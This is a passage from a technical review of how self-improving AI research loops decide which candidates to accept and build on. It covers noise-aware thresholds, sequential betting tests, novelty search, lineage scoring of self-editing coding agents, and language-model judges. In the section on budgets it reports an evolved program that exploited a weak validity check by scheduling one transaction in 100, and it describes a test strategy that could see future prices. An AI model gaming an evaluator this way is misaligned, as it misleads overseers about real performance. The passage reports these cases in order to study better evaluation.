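Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found similar conditions in loops where language models rewrite their own instructions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the setting. They give a formula for the best threshold in a single decision, assuming normal distributions and independent noise:

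threshold = −*μ* × *e*² / *s*²

Here *μ* is the average true effect of a proposal, *s* is how widely the true effects vary, and *e* is the noise in the measured gain. If *μ* is negative, a challenger should have to beat the incumbent by more than the threshold.

The formula gives different thresholds for small changes and bold ones. If *e* is 1, small edits that lose 0.1 on average and have a spread of 0.3 need a measured gain of about 1.1, while bold proposals that lose 2 on average but have a spread of 2 need only 0.5. The typical bold proposal is much worse, but a high score from one is more likely to reflect a real improvement. The formula covers only the immediate gain, not any later progress in the new direction.

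The designer needs to measure the noise before setting a threshold. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports three runs of an unchanged robot agent, which completed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks. Although the totals were nearly the same, 20 of the tasks changed between success and failure from run to run. For a set of 33 tasks, the paper estimates that the smallest gain a single run of each version could reliably detect was about 25 percentage points. With three runs of each, the smallest detectable gain fell to 14 points.

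The table below compares several rules for the example where the incumbent has a true quality of 0 and a stored score of 2.5. The rules that use fresh runs give each method four runs.

| Rule for keeping the challenger | 1 unit worse | Equally good | 1 unit better | 2 units better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial beats the stored score | 0.02% | 0.6% | 7% | 31% |
| One trial beats the stored score by 1 | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 7% |
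| Fresh average is higher | 8% | 50% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Fresh average is higher by 0.5 | 2% | 24% | 76% | 98% |
| Lower confidence bound on the gain is above 0 | 0.1% | 5% | 41% | 88% |
| Upper confidence bound on the gain is above 0 | 59% | 95% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A minimum margin is easy to apply, and Chandran and colleagues used one in their more compute-intensive system. However, adding a margin to an inflated score increases false rejections. A margin works better with fresh averages, where it also prevents trivial gains from displacing the incumbent.

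*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a system that accepts a candidate immediately if it beats the incumbent by more than two noise units. If the gain is smaller, the system reruns the candidate with a new random seed before accepting it. This saves compute and catches some candidates that won by luck. But the system still rejects a good challenger that scores below a lucky incumbent, because it only reruns candidates that beat the incumbent the first time.

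The 95% lower confidence bound in the table is a cautious estimate of the gain, equal to the measured gain minus 1.645 times its standard deviation. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes requiring this bound to exceed a practical minimum on at least one main measure and not to fall too far below zero on any protected measure. The rule protects strongly against false acceptances but needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of accepting a challenger that is one unit better, the loop must run each method 13 times, or about 50 times if the challenger is half a unit better.

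If the upper confidence bound on the challenger's advantage is above zero, the challenger could plausibly be better. That is far too weak a reason to replace the incumbent, but it is a reasonable one to keep testing the challenger. This rule almost always keeps a challenger that is one unit better, but keeps one that is two units worse only 12% of the time. A loop can therefore replace the incumbent only when the lower bound is above zero, drop the challenger only when the upper bound is below zero, and run more tests in between. It also needs a limit on those tests, because testing two equally good methods could otherwise go on for a very long time.

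### What tests of acceptance rules have found

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a test that stops as soon as the evidence is clear. The incumbent and the challenger answer the same questions, and the test counts only those that exactly one of them gets right. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time only the challenger is right, and halves it each time only the incumbent is right. The loop accepts the challenger if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. A challenger that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

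In an experiment with one large improvement hidden among noisy proposals, 30% to 42% of the changes accepted by keep-or-revert brought no real gain. The betting test accepted only the real improvement. When the hidden improvement was smaller, keep-or-revert gained 18 percentage points and the betting test gained 14.

The fixed bet can cause false rejections of smaller improvements. A challenger that wins 60% of the questions on which the two differ is clearly better, but each loss reduces its stake by more than a win increases it, so the stake tends to shrink. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is below one half, however many questions there are. A smaller bet would fix this but would take longer to accept large improvements.

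The 5% limit also applies to each decision, not to the whole run. A loop that tests 100 worthless proposals could falsely accept up to five on average. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) proposes a method that controls errors across rounds.

A rule that makes better individual decisions doesn't necessarily produce a better final result. Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance and compared keep-or-revert with three stricter rules, none of which did better over whole runs. Choosing a winner on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half scored an average of 1.6 points lower than keep-or-revert, a difference that could be due to chance. On a question-classification task, a conventional significance test scored 7.4 points lower than keep-or-revert with one model and 12.3 points lower with another.

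On that task, increasing the evaluation set from 16 questions to 256 raised the real gain with the smaller model from 13.7 to 24.2 points, although it made no clear difference in mathematics. With 16 questions, the loops' own final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions, compared with 1 to 5 points higher with 256.

Hu and Tang suggest scoring the starting version and the current one on 64 questions that the loop never uses for selection. This removes the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points. The experiments changed only a model's instructions, so they don't test whether fresh reruns help a new architecture replace an old one.

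### A trading loop with a high bar

Strict evaluation makes sense in finance because most trading strategies that appear to work are worthless, a false acceptance can lose money, and researchers can't rerun market history with a new random seed. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) reports about two dozen campaigns with a loop designed for these conditions.

A language model proposes strategies in a fixed format, and separate code tests them on three successive periods of market data. To pass the first two, a strategy must make money after costs, still make money if costs are higher, have a lower confidence bound above zero and include enough trades. The loop can test each strategy on the third period only once, even if the test crashes.

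One strategy sold options on a Nasdaq-100 index fund on Mondays and Tuesdays only. Its results are given as a Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the variability of returns.

| Period | Trades | Sharpe ratio | Average profit per trade (% of spread width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 221 | 2.94 | 5.69 |
| Validation | 43 | 3.34 | 4.82 |
| Held-out test | 72 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

A loop that stopped after validation would have accepted the strategy. The held-out result comes from only 72 trades, so it doesn't prove that the strategy had no advantage. But the profit per trade had fallen by about 90%, and the strategy lost money in one half of the period, so rejecting it was sensible.

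Stricter statistical tests can't catch every false acceptance. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a similar system that raises its threshold as the agent tries more strategies. The researchers also tested a deliberately flawed strategy that could see future prices. Its Sharpe ratio of 35 easily passed the statistical tests, and only restricting the data available to the agent would have stopped it. In Zhang's loop, a strategy passed every validation condition although 56% of its payoff came from the market's own movement. Zhang then added a test that removes this part of the return.

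The high bar probably also causes some false rejections. The best version of another options strategy met seven of eight conditions and narrowly missed the last. Two other candidates failed because the loop doubled an assumed trading cost that nobody had measured. Zhang now reports the highest trading cost at which each strategy would still pass, so that someone who later measures the real cost can tell which rejections to reconsider.

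## Choosing which candidates to build on

A keep-or-revert rule uses one comparison to decide both which version is the best so far and which version the agent will edit next. A loop can make these decisions separately, keeping the incumbent for any purpose that needs the best available version while building some of its experiments on candidates that score lower. To do so, it needs an archive of past candidates and a rule for choosing among them. Keeping a weak candidate in the archive uses almost no resources until the loop runs trials on it.

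### How building on the best score traps a search

A local optimum is a candidate that every small change makes worse, although a better one exists elsewhere. *The effect of elitist fitness-based selection on the escape from local optima* (Chen, 2025) shows that keeping only the best-scoring candidates can make a search reject the exploratory ones that would lead it out of a local optimum. Many popular search methods then amount to random search around that optimum.

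As an invented example, suppose the incumbent method is at the top of a hill, with a score of 80. A taller hill rises evenly from a score of 60 at its edge to 90 at its peak, and a bold change to the method lands at a random point on it. If the method has one adjustable setting, the new version beats 80 one time in three. With ten settings, it does so about once in 59,000 attempts, because nearly all of a ten-dimensional hill lies close to its edge. A keep-or-revert rule discards all the other attempts, although small improvements to any of them would eventually lead to 90.

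### Novelty search in deceptive mazes

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if following the score is unlikely to lead to the goal in a reasonable time. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, people first have to push their fingers further in.

Their experiment evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through one of two mazes. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four for the direction of the goal. In the ordinary version, a robot's score depended on how close it was to the goal when time ran out. Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal, so a robot stuck in one scored well. In the harder maze, the search had to go through robots with much lower scores before it could find one that reached the goal.

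Novelty search ignores the distance to the goal and rewards robots for ending up somewhere new. The novelty of a robot *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μ*ᵢ)

The neighbours *μ*ᵢ come from the current population and from an archive of robots that were unusually novel when they first appeared. If dozens of robots have already stopped within 2 units of one another in a dead end, the next one to stop there has a novelty of about 2. A robot that stops 30 units from all the others has a novelty of 30, even if it is further from the goal. The search uses the goal only as a stopping condition.

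On the harder maze, the search based on distance almost always failed, while novelty search succeeded in nearly every attempt. Both evolved the networks in the same way, so the difference came from what they rewarded. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those from a search that pursued the objective directly.

These results depend on the robot having only a small number of ways to behave. Walls limit where it can stop, and once the search has tried the easy places, only the harder ones are new. Lehman and Stanley recommend novelty search for deceptive problems where the task restricts the possible behaviours and there is an intuitive way to describe them. Most research loops meet neither condition. A training script can fail in almost unlimited ways, and each new kind of failure would count as novel. A loop with expensive trials could instead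 use novelty to choose among candidates that already run correctly and reach a minimum score.

### MAP-Elites, islands and age layers

Other methods still use the score but restrict which candidates compete with each other.

**MAP-Elites** divides possible designs into cells by features the designer chooses, and keeps the best candidate in each cell. For language models, the features might be the type of attention layer and the amount of memory used. A new kind of layer that scores 72 can be kept alongside an incumbent that scores 85, because the two are in different cells. If the chosen features don't distinguish them, they share a cell and only the incumbent is kept.

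**Islands** are separate populations that search in parallel and occasionally exchange candidates. This lets one population work on a direction that would have lost a direct comparison with the leading candidate. However, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *PACEvolve* that existing systems typically replace the worst islands with copies of the best ones on a fixed schedule. An island working on a direction that is slow to show gains may therefore be lost at the next scheduled replacement.

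Their alternative intervenes only when an island stops improving. If *s* is the island's best error so far and *r* is the lowest error it could reach, an improvement at step *t* counts as

*R*ₜ = (*s*ₜ₋₁ − *s*ₜ) / (*s*ₜ₋₁ − *r*)

which is the share of the remaining gap that it closes. Going from 10 to 8 with a limit of 0 counts as 0.2, and so does going from 1 to 0.8. When a running average of *R* falls below a threshold, the island either returns to an earlier version of its own work or borrows from another island. An island that is behind but still improving can carry on. The rule needs a value for *r*, which is easy to give for an error rate but may be a guess for other scores.

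**Age layers** make candidates compete mainly with others whose ancestors entered the search at about the same time. This gives new candidates time to improve before they compete with lines refined over hundreds of trials. Cheney and colleagues apply the same idea to one part of a design when they protect new robot bodies.

All three methods spread the trials more thinly. If a loop divides 100 trials equally among 20 cells, each gets five, fewer than the nine that direction B needed to overtake the incumbent in the earlier example. Lehman and Stanley also note that methods of this kind can fail if local optima are everywhere, because the score still guides the search within each group.

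### Scoring a candidate by its descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a candidate by its descendants. The candidates are coding agents, programs that use a language model to solve software problems. An agent can also edit its own code, and the edited copy is its child. Repeated edits produce a family tree, and the loop must choose which agent produces each new child.

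Two earlier systems used benchmark scores to choose which agents to build on. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) always builds on the agent with the best score. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on each agent's score and its number of children. But an agent that is good at the benchmark may be poor at improving its own code, and a weaker agent may have much better descendants. Wang and colleagues call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch.

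A clade is an agent together with all its descendants, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent *a* is the performance that the best member of its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search:

CMP(*a*) = E[ max *U*(*a*′) ]

Here *U* is true performance on the tasks, and the maximum covers every *a*′ in the clade when the budget runs out. (This form assumes that the search picks its final agent by true performance.) CMP depends on the future, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it from the test results so far:

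estimated CMP(*a*) = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

This estimate is a lineage score. The table below calculates it for an invented tree in which the original agent, R, has two children, A and B, which each have two children.

| Agent | Parent | Own tests passed | Own score | Clade's tests passed | Lineage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 8 of 20 | 40% | 65 of 120 | 54% |
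| A | R | 14 of 20 | 70% | 21 of 40 | 53% |
| A1 | A | 3 of 10 | 30% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| A2 | A | 4 of 10 | 40% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| B | R | 10 of 20 | 50% | 36 of 60 | 60% |
| B1 | B | 13 of 20 | 65% | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| B2 | B | 13 of 20 | 65% | 13 of 20 | 65% |

A has the best benchmark score, but both of its children are much worse, so its lineage score puts it fifth out of seven. B scores 20 points lower than A on its own tests but ranks above A by lineage because both of B's children improved on their parent.

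The estimate is an average, whereas CMP measures the best member of the clade. HGM narrows this difference by giving more tests to agents that do well, so the strongest members count for more in the average.

### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses

HGM does not simply pick the agent with the highest lineage score. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems, which draws a random number for each agent and picks the highest. The number comes from the distribution

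Beta(*τ*(1 + passes), *τ*(1 + failures))

which is centred close to the lineage score and is narrower for clades with more test results. With *τ* = 1, the draw for A beats the draw for B about 23% of the time. If the method used only each agent's own tests, A would win about 90% of the time.

The factor *τ* equals the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it grows during the run and makes the choices less random. With a tenth of the budget left, *τ* is 10 and A beats B only about 1% of the time.

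HGM also decides separately when to test agents and when to create new ones. It creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests this allows about 55 agents, or roughly 15 tests each. Earlier systems tested every new agent on a whole batch of tasks, but HGM runs one task at a time and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It chooses which agent to test by applying Thompson sampling to the agents' own results. At the end, it returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its own success rate. An agent can therefore have many children even if its own success rate is too low for it to be returned.

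### The problem of a new branch

A new agent has no descendants, so its lineage score starts out equal to its own test score, which is the number the lineage score is meant to correct.

Suppose B has a third child that tries a completely new approach and passes three of its first ten tests. These results also count towards B's clade and lower B's lineage score from 60% to 56%. Even so, with *τ* = 1, the child's draw beats B's only about 7% of the time, and it also has to beat every other agent's. The child will probably have no children of its own for a long time, so its lineage score can't improve. Lineage scores therefore offer little help to a new direction whose first version is poor, although they can rescue an agent whose children have done well.

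A loop could guarantee each new direction a few children before applying the lineage score. In a run of 55 agents, guaranteeing three children to each of five directions would use 15 agents, so the loop would need to choose those directions carefully.

The parallel version of HGM unintentionally favours new agents. Easy tasks finish sooner than hard ones, so the first results to arrive are better than average. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks, after which their success rates dropped quickly. The bias had almost disappeared once an agent had more than 50 results, but most agents in a run of 800 tests have far fewer.

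### What Theorem 1 assumes

The other half of the system's name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. Theorem 1 states that a loop with access to every agent's true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. It assumes that:

- only the performance of the final agent matters;
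- an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the test takes place or on earlier tests;
- searching for proofs uses none of the budget;
- each self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.

The proof uses a simplified setting in which the machine keeps either a parent or its child. The true CMP of each is the expected final result of keeping it, so the best decision is to keep the one with the higher true CMP. The theorem does not cover the estimate of CMP, which is a pooled pass rate from past tests. That rate can be far from the future performance of the best descendant, especially in a clade with few members.

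### How well lineage scores predict success

To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues measured how well each method's score for an agent correlated with the best result among that agent's descendants in completed search trees. They used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the Polyglot programming benchmark. In the weighted columns, agents count for more if their scores are based on more tests.

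| Score used for prediction | SWE-bench, weighted | Polyglot, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| DGM: agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.383 | 0.406 | 0.357 |
| HGM: lineage score | 0.778 | 0.626 | 0.512 | 0.873 |

The lineage score did best in every column, although its lead on SWE-bench is small without weighting. The benchmark scores of SICA and DGM also had some predictive value, since all their correlations are positive.

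The researchers left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch that contained its best descendant, to avoid predicting a result from itself. The test shows that an agent's other branches help predict its best one. It can't assess an agent with fewer than two branches, because nothing is left to predict from. The correlations also use the finished trees, which contain more information than HGM has when it makes early choices.

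### Benchmark results

The three methods started from the same agent and had up to 800 tests each.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM came first on both benchmarks and used much less computing time. But its lead over DGM on SWE-bench is only two tasks out of 60, and the table has only one result per method. SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests. HGM also differs from the others in several ways, including one-task testing and parallel execution, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the lineage score contributed.

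In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. The researchers then tried this agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent with the same language model. So most of the improvement carried over to the new tasks. However, the researchers did not compare this run with a search guided by ordinary scores.

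### How current loops narrow

Work on Amazon's book-embedding system, which Chandran and colleagues call System A, shows that a research loop can stop producing new ideas while improvement is still possible. System A represents each book as a list of 128 numbers, and books that the same customers buy should have similar lists. A loop with a single agent stalled at a score of 4.17%, compared with 3.79% for the engineers' version. Adding a second agent that corrected code before each run raised the score to 5.48% before progress slowed again. The research agent had spent five iterations combining the same compressed features in different ways.

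At this point a third agent, the critic, intervened. It suggests a new strategy if the best score has risen by less than 8% over five iterations. The team found that a three-iteration window made the critic react to noise and that an eight-iteration window wasted computing. The critic wrote that the gap was "not a modeling problem" and told the research agent to represent each book by the books that customers bought with it. The score rose to 5.98% within three iterations, and later work using the same approach raised it to 6.90%.

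That peak comes from the most favourable of 11 evaluation dates. The average over all 11 was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the engineers' result, compared with 1.82 times at the peak. Chandran and colleagues also acknowledge that they added the agents one after another in a single project, so they can't rule out that more iterations alone would have brought some of the gain.

The critic changed what the loop tried, but a new direction still had to beat the incumbent by the usual margin to be accepted. This one did so quickly. A direction that was slower to improve would have needed a change to the acceptance rule or to how the loop chose which version to build on.

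Agents can also narrow their search without any keep-or-revert rule. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 hours and eight graphics processors to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. The agents tried varied ideas at first, but once something worked, they mostly adjusted settings and combined copies of the same model, a pattern the researchers call exploration collapse. For example, an agent might find a helpful activation function in the first hour, then spend the rest of the run tuning learning rates and random seeds around it.

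They wrote three sets of instructions to counter this and two other weaknesses. One has the agent read widely and plan ambitious experiments before it starts, and another covers how to use the processors efficiently. The third is an hourly checklist with questions such as whether a domain expert would find the current experiment interesting. With all three, Claude Opus 4.6's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and that of OpenAI's Codex rose from 4.4% to 8.1%.

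A few large gains account for much of this. The median improvement for Opus rose less, from 5.6% to about 8.5%, and Codex did better on only 12 of the 20 benchmarks. The experiment tested the three sets of instructions only together, so the checklist's share of the gain is unknown.

Yan and colleagues suggest that the agent's own record of past work causes part of the problem. Most attempts fail, so the record is mostly failures, and a language model that reads it tends to propose similar ideas. Their system stores broad ideas separately from individual experiments, summarises old results and drops the least promising ideas. It also keeps a permanent list of rejected ideas, which has the same benefits and risks as the Amazon team's record of failures.

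### When greedy search is enough

A greedy search, such as keep-or-revert, builds only on the best candidate so far. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) found that greedy search can compete with much more complicated methods. They compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks, with three runs per task and 100 experiments per run. All the agents used the same language model and code editor, so the differences came from their strategies. The score is the improvement over the starting method as a fraction of the range from the worst possible result to the best.

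Karpathy's keep-or-revert method averaged 0.192. The AI Scientist v2, a tree search that can return to earlier branches, was the best of the other five methods and averaged 0.193. The remaining four averaged between 0.132 and 0.178.

The two leaders did well on different tasks. Zou and colleagues divided the tasks into nine where small code changes often produced gains and nine where they rarely did. They also built an adaptive agent that starts with greedy search. If it makes no progress for a set number of experiments, it switches to developing several of its best earlier candidates in turn.

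| Strategy | All 18 tasks | Gains frequent | Gains rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| Tree search (The AI Scientist v2) | 0.193 | 0.319 | 0.067 |
| Adaptive search | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |

Greedy search ranked first among the seven agents where gains were frequent and sixth where they were rare. This is expected, since exploring elsewhere wastes trials when most edits help. When almost none do, a loop that discards every edit without an immediate gain has nothing to build on.

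The researchers divided the tasks after the runs, based on the agents' gains, so a designer can't use the division to predict which kind of task they have. The adaptive agent's lead is also uncertain. On one continual-learning task, the tree search averaged 0.349 with a standard deviation of 0.339 over three runs. Chance on that task alone could easily shift the tree search's overall average by 0.011, and the adaptive agent led by only 0.015. Still, the switching rule is easy to adopt if the loop saves its earlier candidates during the greedy phase.

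The same experiments give little reason to pursue variety for its own sake, since the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried had almost no correlation with its final result (0.01). Agents that moved further from the starting code did slightly better (0.12), as did those that concentrated on fewer directions of change. OpenEvolve, which uses islands and MAP-Elites, tried the most distinct kinds of solution but stayed closest to the starting code, so an archive can hold many different programs without containing a new direction.

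### Elo, Pareto and greedy selection

*RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) compared three methods of choosing which candidates to build on, each with a budget of 1,500 evaluations. One was a greedy method adapted from Karpathy's loop. Another was GEPA, a Pareto method that keeps every candidate that does best on at least one example.

Their own method gives each candidate an Elo rating, like a chess player's. In each round, three candidates attempt the same 20 randomly chosen examples. Beating a candidate with the same rating earns 16 points, and beating one rated 200 points higher earns about 24. The winner goes on to the next round with a newly written candidate. The third place goes to one picked at random from the two highest-rated of the others, so a candidate can lose a round and still influence later ones.

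They also tested a greedy version of their own system, in which one champion faces one challenger and wins any tie.

| Task | Elo | Greedy version of the same system | Karpathy's loop, adapted | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (accuracy) | 65.8% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 58.5% |
| Database queries (accuracy) | 64.5% | 62.1% | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| Financial questions (accuracy) | 50.4% | 47.9% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
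| Cloud scheduling (cost, lower is better) | 90.7 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 89.3 |

Elo beat the adapted loop and GEPA on three of the four tasks. It lost on cloud scheduling, where the winning program had fewer than 90 lines and small adjustments may have been enough. But Elo and the greedy version of the same system each beat the other on two tasks, so most of the advantage probably came from features they share. One of these lets the agent test and revise each new candidate before it enters the competition. Without that step, Elo's score on financial questions fell from 50.4% to 41.2%, below the adapted loop's 48.2%.

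The systems also differ in how they divide their evaluations. GEPA checks each promising candidate on 100 to 200 examples, which leaves room for only about 7 to 13 of them. Elo uses 20 examples per round, which allows about 21 rounds but makes each one very noisy. If three candidates have true accuracies of 70%, 69% and 68%, the best one wins a round only about 45% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Borthwick and colleagues accept these errors because a losing candidate can stay in the pool, whereas a keep-or-revert loop with equally noisy tests would discard it.

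### How the budget changes the ranking

A comparison made at one budget may not hold at another. *Evolution or Illusion?* covers three strategies for evolving programs with language models, each with 40 independent runs of 200 iterations on five tasks. The table gives the expected best score on one task, planning data transfers between cloud regions, where higher is better.

| Strategy | One run | Best of 40 runs |
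|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

A team that can do only one run should choose AdaEvolve, while a team that can do 40 should choose EvoX. EvoX's results evidently vary more between runs, which makes a single run riskier but helps when the team keeps only the best of many.

Restarting from scratch is another way out of a local optimum, and it needs no archive. How much of the budget should go to restarts depends on the strategy. On a task about scheduling language model requests, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The best run length was often well below 200 iterations, so longer runs would have wasted trials that could have gone to new starts.

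More runs also mean more chances to find a flaw in the evaluator. On a third task, scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve's best score over 40 runs was 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. The winning program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload but still passed the validity check. This trick appeared in two of the 40 runs, so a team that ran the strategy only once would probably have missed it.

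The researchers calculated the results for every combination of runs and iterations from the logs of the same 40 runs. A team that saves the scores from each iteration can do the same for its own loop with no extra computation. Predicting the best split between runs and iterations for a new task without such data remains an open problem.

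## Using language models and reviewers as judges

Most of the selection rules described so far start from a measured score. When measurement takes too long, or nobody has a good measure, a loop can use a judge instead. The judge is a language model or a person who reads about the work and gives an opinion.

A judge may choose which idea gets the next training run, or rank competing lines of work, as Google's AI co-scientist does with scientific hypotheses. Some systems also write papers, which a judge then reviews. Automated review already works at a large scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference produced an AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day.

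Judging ideas before running them saves computation, but it makes false rejections even harder to notice. The only record of a rejected idea is the judge's opinion, without even the score that a failed test would have produced.

### The familiarity hypothesis

A language model learns from existing text, so it may favour methods that resemble the ones in that text. If so, a research loop that uses the model as a judge would tend to reject new directions, even good ones.

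A language model judge could plausibly underrate new directions because it assigns low probability to text about them. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) links high perplexity in papers to greater later influence. But a model can assign low probability to a text without giving it a low rating, and the paper proposes using perplexity to find promising work.

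*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) works out what would happen if an AI referee favoured papers that agree with it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the referee's answer is wrong. It accepts every paper that agrees with it, but only a share *r* of those that disagree. If original papers are right with probability *q* = 0.8, then on average 80 out of 100 disagree with the referee and 20 agree. The referee accepts 80*r* correct papers and 20 wrong ones, so most accepted papers are wrong if *r* is below 0.25.

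If a share *s* of all papers merely repeats the AI's answer, the correct papers keep their majority only when

*s* < 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*))

With *r* = 0.5, the limit is about one paper in six. The model assumes that the referee favours agreement, so it is not evidence that real referees do.

### Predicting results before a run

*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which code change will work before anyone runs it. The study used public logs from AutoSOTA, a project in which an agent tries to improve the code behind published machine learning papers.

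The benchmark has 366 pairs of changes from 39 tasks. In 296 pairs, both changes start from the same version of the code, and only one improved the result. In the other 70, both helped, and the correct answer is the one that helped more. The judge reads what each change does, why it should work and how to implement it, but not its result. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a verdict counts only if the judge picks the same change both times. The accuracy figures cover only pairs with a verdict and are averages over three models.

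With no information about earlier attempts, the judges were right 79.5% of the time on the 296 pairs. On the full benchmark, accuracy was 82.8% early in a run but only 56.9% once the loop had accepted three or more changes. Meanwhile, the share of pairs that got a verdict rose from 76% to 85%. Ji and Ding call this the confidence cliff.

The judges in that comparison saw no history, so it can't have misled them. History helped in every form that Ji and Ding tried. Their own method finds earlier attempts at the same task that resemble the candidate, and lists each on one line with whether it worked. The table covers only decisions made after three or more accepted changes.

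| What the judge sees of earlier attempts | Pairs with a verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 56.9% |
| The full history | 80% | 70.8% |
| The model's reflections on past attempts | 90% | 74.1% |
| A summary | 78% | 80.9% |
| Similar attempts and their outcomes | 77% | 83.5% |
| Similar attempts, successes only | 82% | 78.9% |
| Similar attempts, failures only | 74% | 76.1% |

Accuracy may have fallen because later changes are harder to judge, rather than because changes accumulated. The comparison between kinds of history is more reliable because every row uses the same pairs, but the difference between the summary and the focused list is not much larger than the run-to-run spread of 1.7 points.

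The method also helped in live loops of 100 experiments, where the judge picked one of five proposals at each step. On Karpathy's language model task, with 30 minutes per experiment, the average improvement was 7.1% for the ordinary loop, 8.4% with a judge and 10.7% with a judge and the focused list. On two other tasks, the full method finished ahead in nine of ten runs. Each choice took 20 extra calls to the judge, which the comparison doesn't count in the budget.

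### How a record can mislead a judge

A record that contains only successes makes every similar proposal look promising. In one of Ji and Ding's runs, the loop raised the weight decay from 0.2 to 0.25, then to 0.30 and 0.35, and kept each change. A judge that reads only these successes cannot tell where further increases stop helping. The table fits this explanation, since judges that saw only successes gave more verdicts and got more of them wrong.

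Including failures helps, but "did not work" in this record means that a change crashed or failed to beat the current best in one run. Like the Amazon team's record of failures, such a list can discourage a second attempt at a good direction. The benchmark can't detect this problem because it scores the judges by the same rule, so a judge with perfect accuracy would reproduce all of keep-or-revert's false rejections.

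Banning everything that resembles a failure is also a mistake. Lowering weight decay had failed before the three increases succeeded. Of the changes that Ji and Ding's system kept, 87% belonged to families that had also produced failures. A simple rule that chose whichever change was less similar to past failures was right 52.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Showing a judge the recorded reasons for failures can also make it less accurate. Adding them lowered late accuracy from 83.5% to 80.6%, and to 54.8% on the pairs that had such a reason. It may be better not to show these reasons to the judge, though a loop can still store them for people who later want to reconsider a rejection.

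### Searching with no other score

In Ji and Ding's loops, a real experiment follows every judgement. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the experiment and uses a language model as the only source of scores. Models give erratic answers when asked whether a whole piece of software is good, so the system first breaks the request into specific requirements, such as that a chart must have a title. The judge marks each requirement as met or not met and suggests improvements. A second model then revises the better candidates, in three rounds with four candidates each.

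On a set of software projects, the final programs met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best of three existing systems. The best program in the first batch already met 48.5%, so about 9 points of the 22-point lead were there from the start, and the search added the other 13.

Over the same three rounds, the share of projects that met every requirement fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. The drop is probably a single project, so it may be chance, but it shows that the average can rise without producing more finished software. On two of the other three benchmarks, the final results were the judge's own scores, so those gains may partly reflect the judge's biases.

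The study is good evidence that a judge can guide a search when people can list what they want in advance. Making that list is harder in research, and the judge gives no credit for a new direction's main advantage if it isn't on the list.

### Ratings before and after the work

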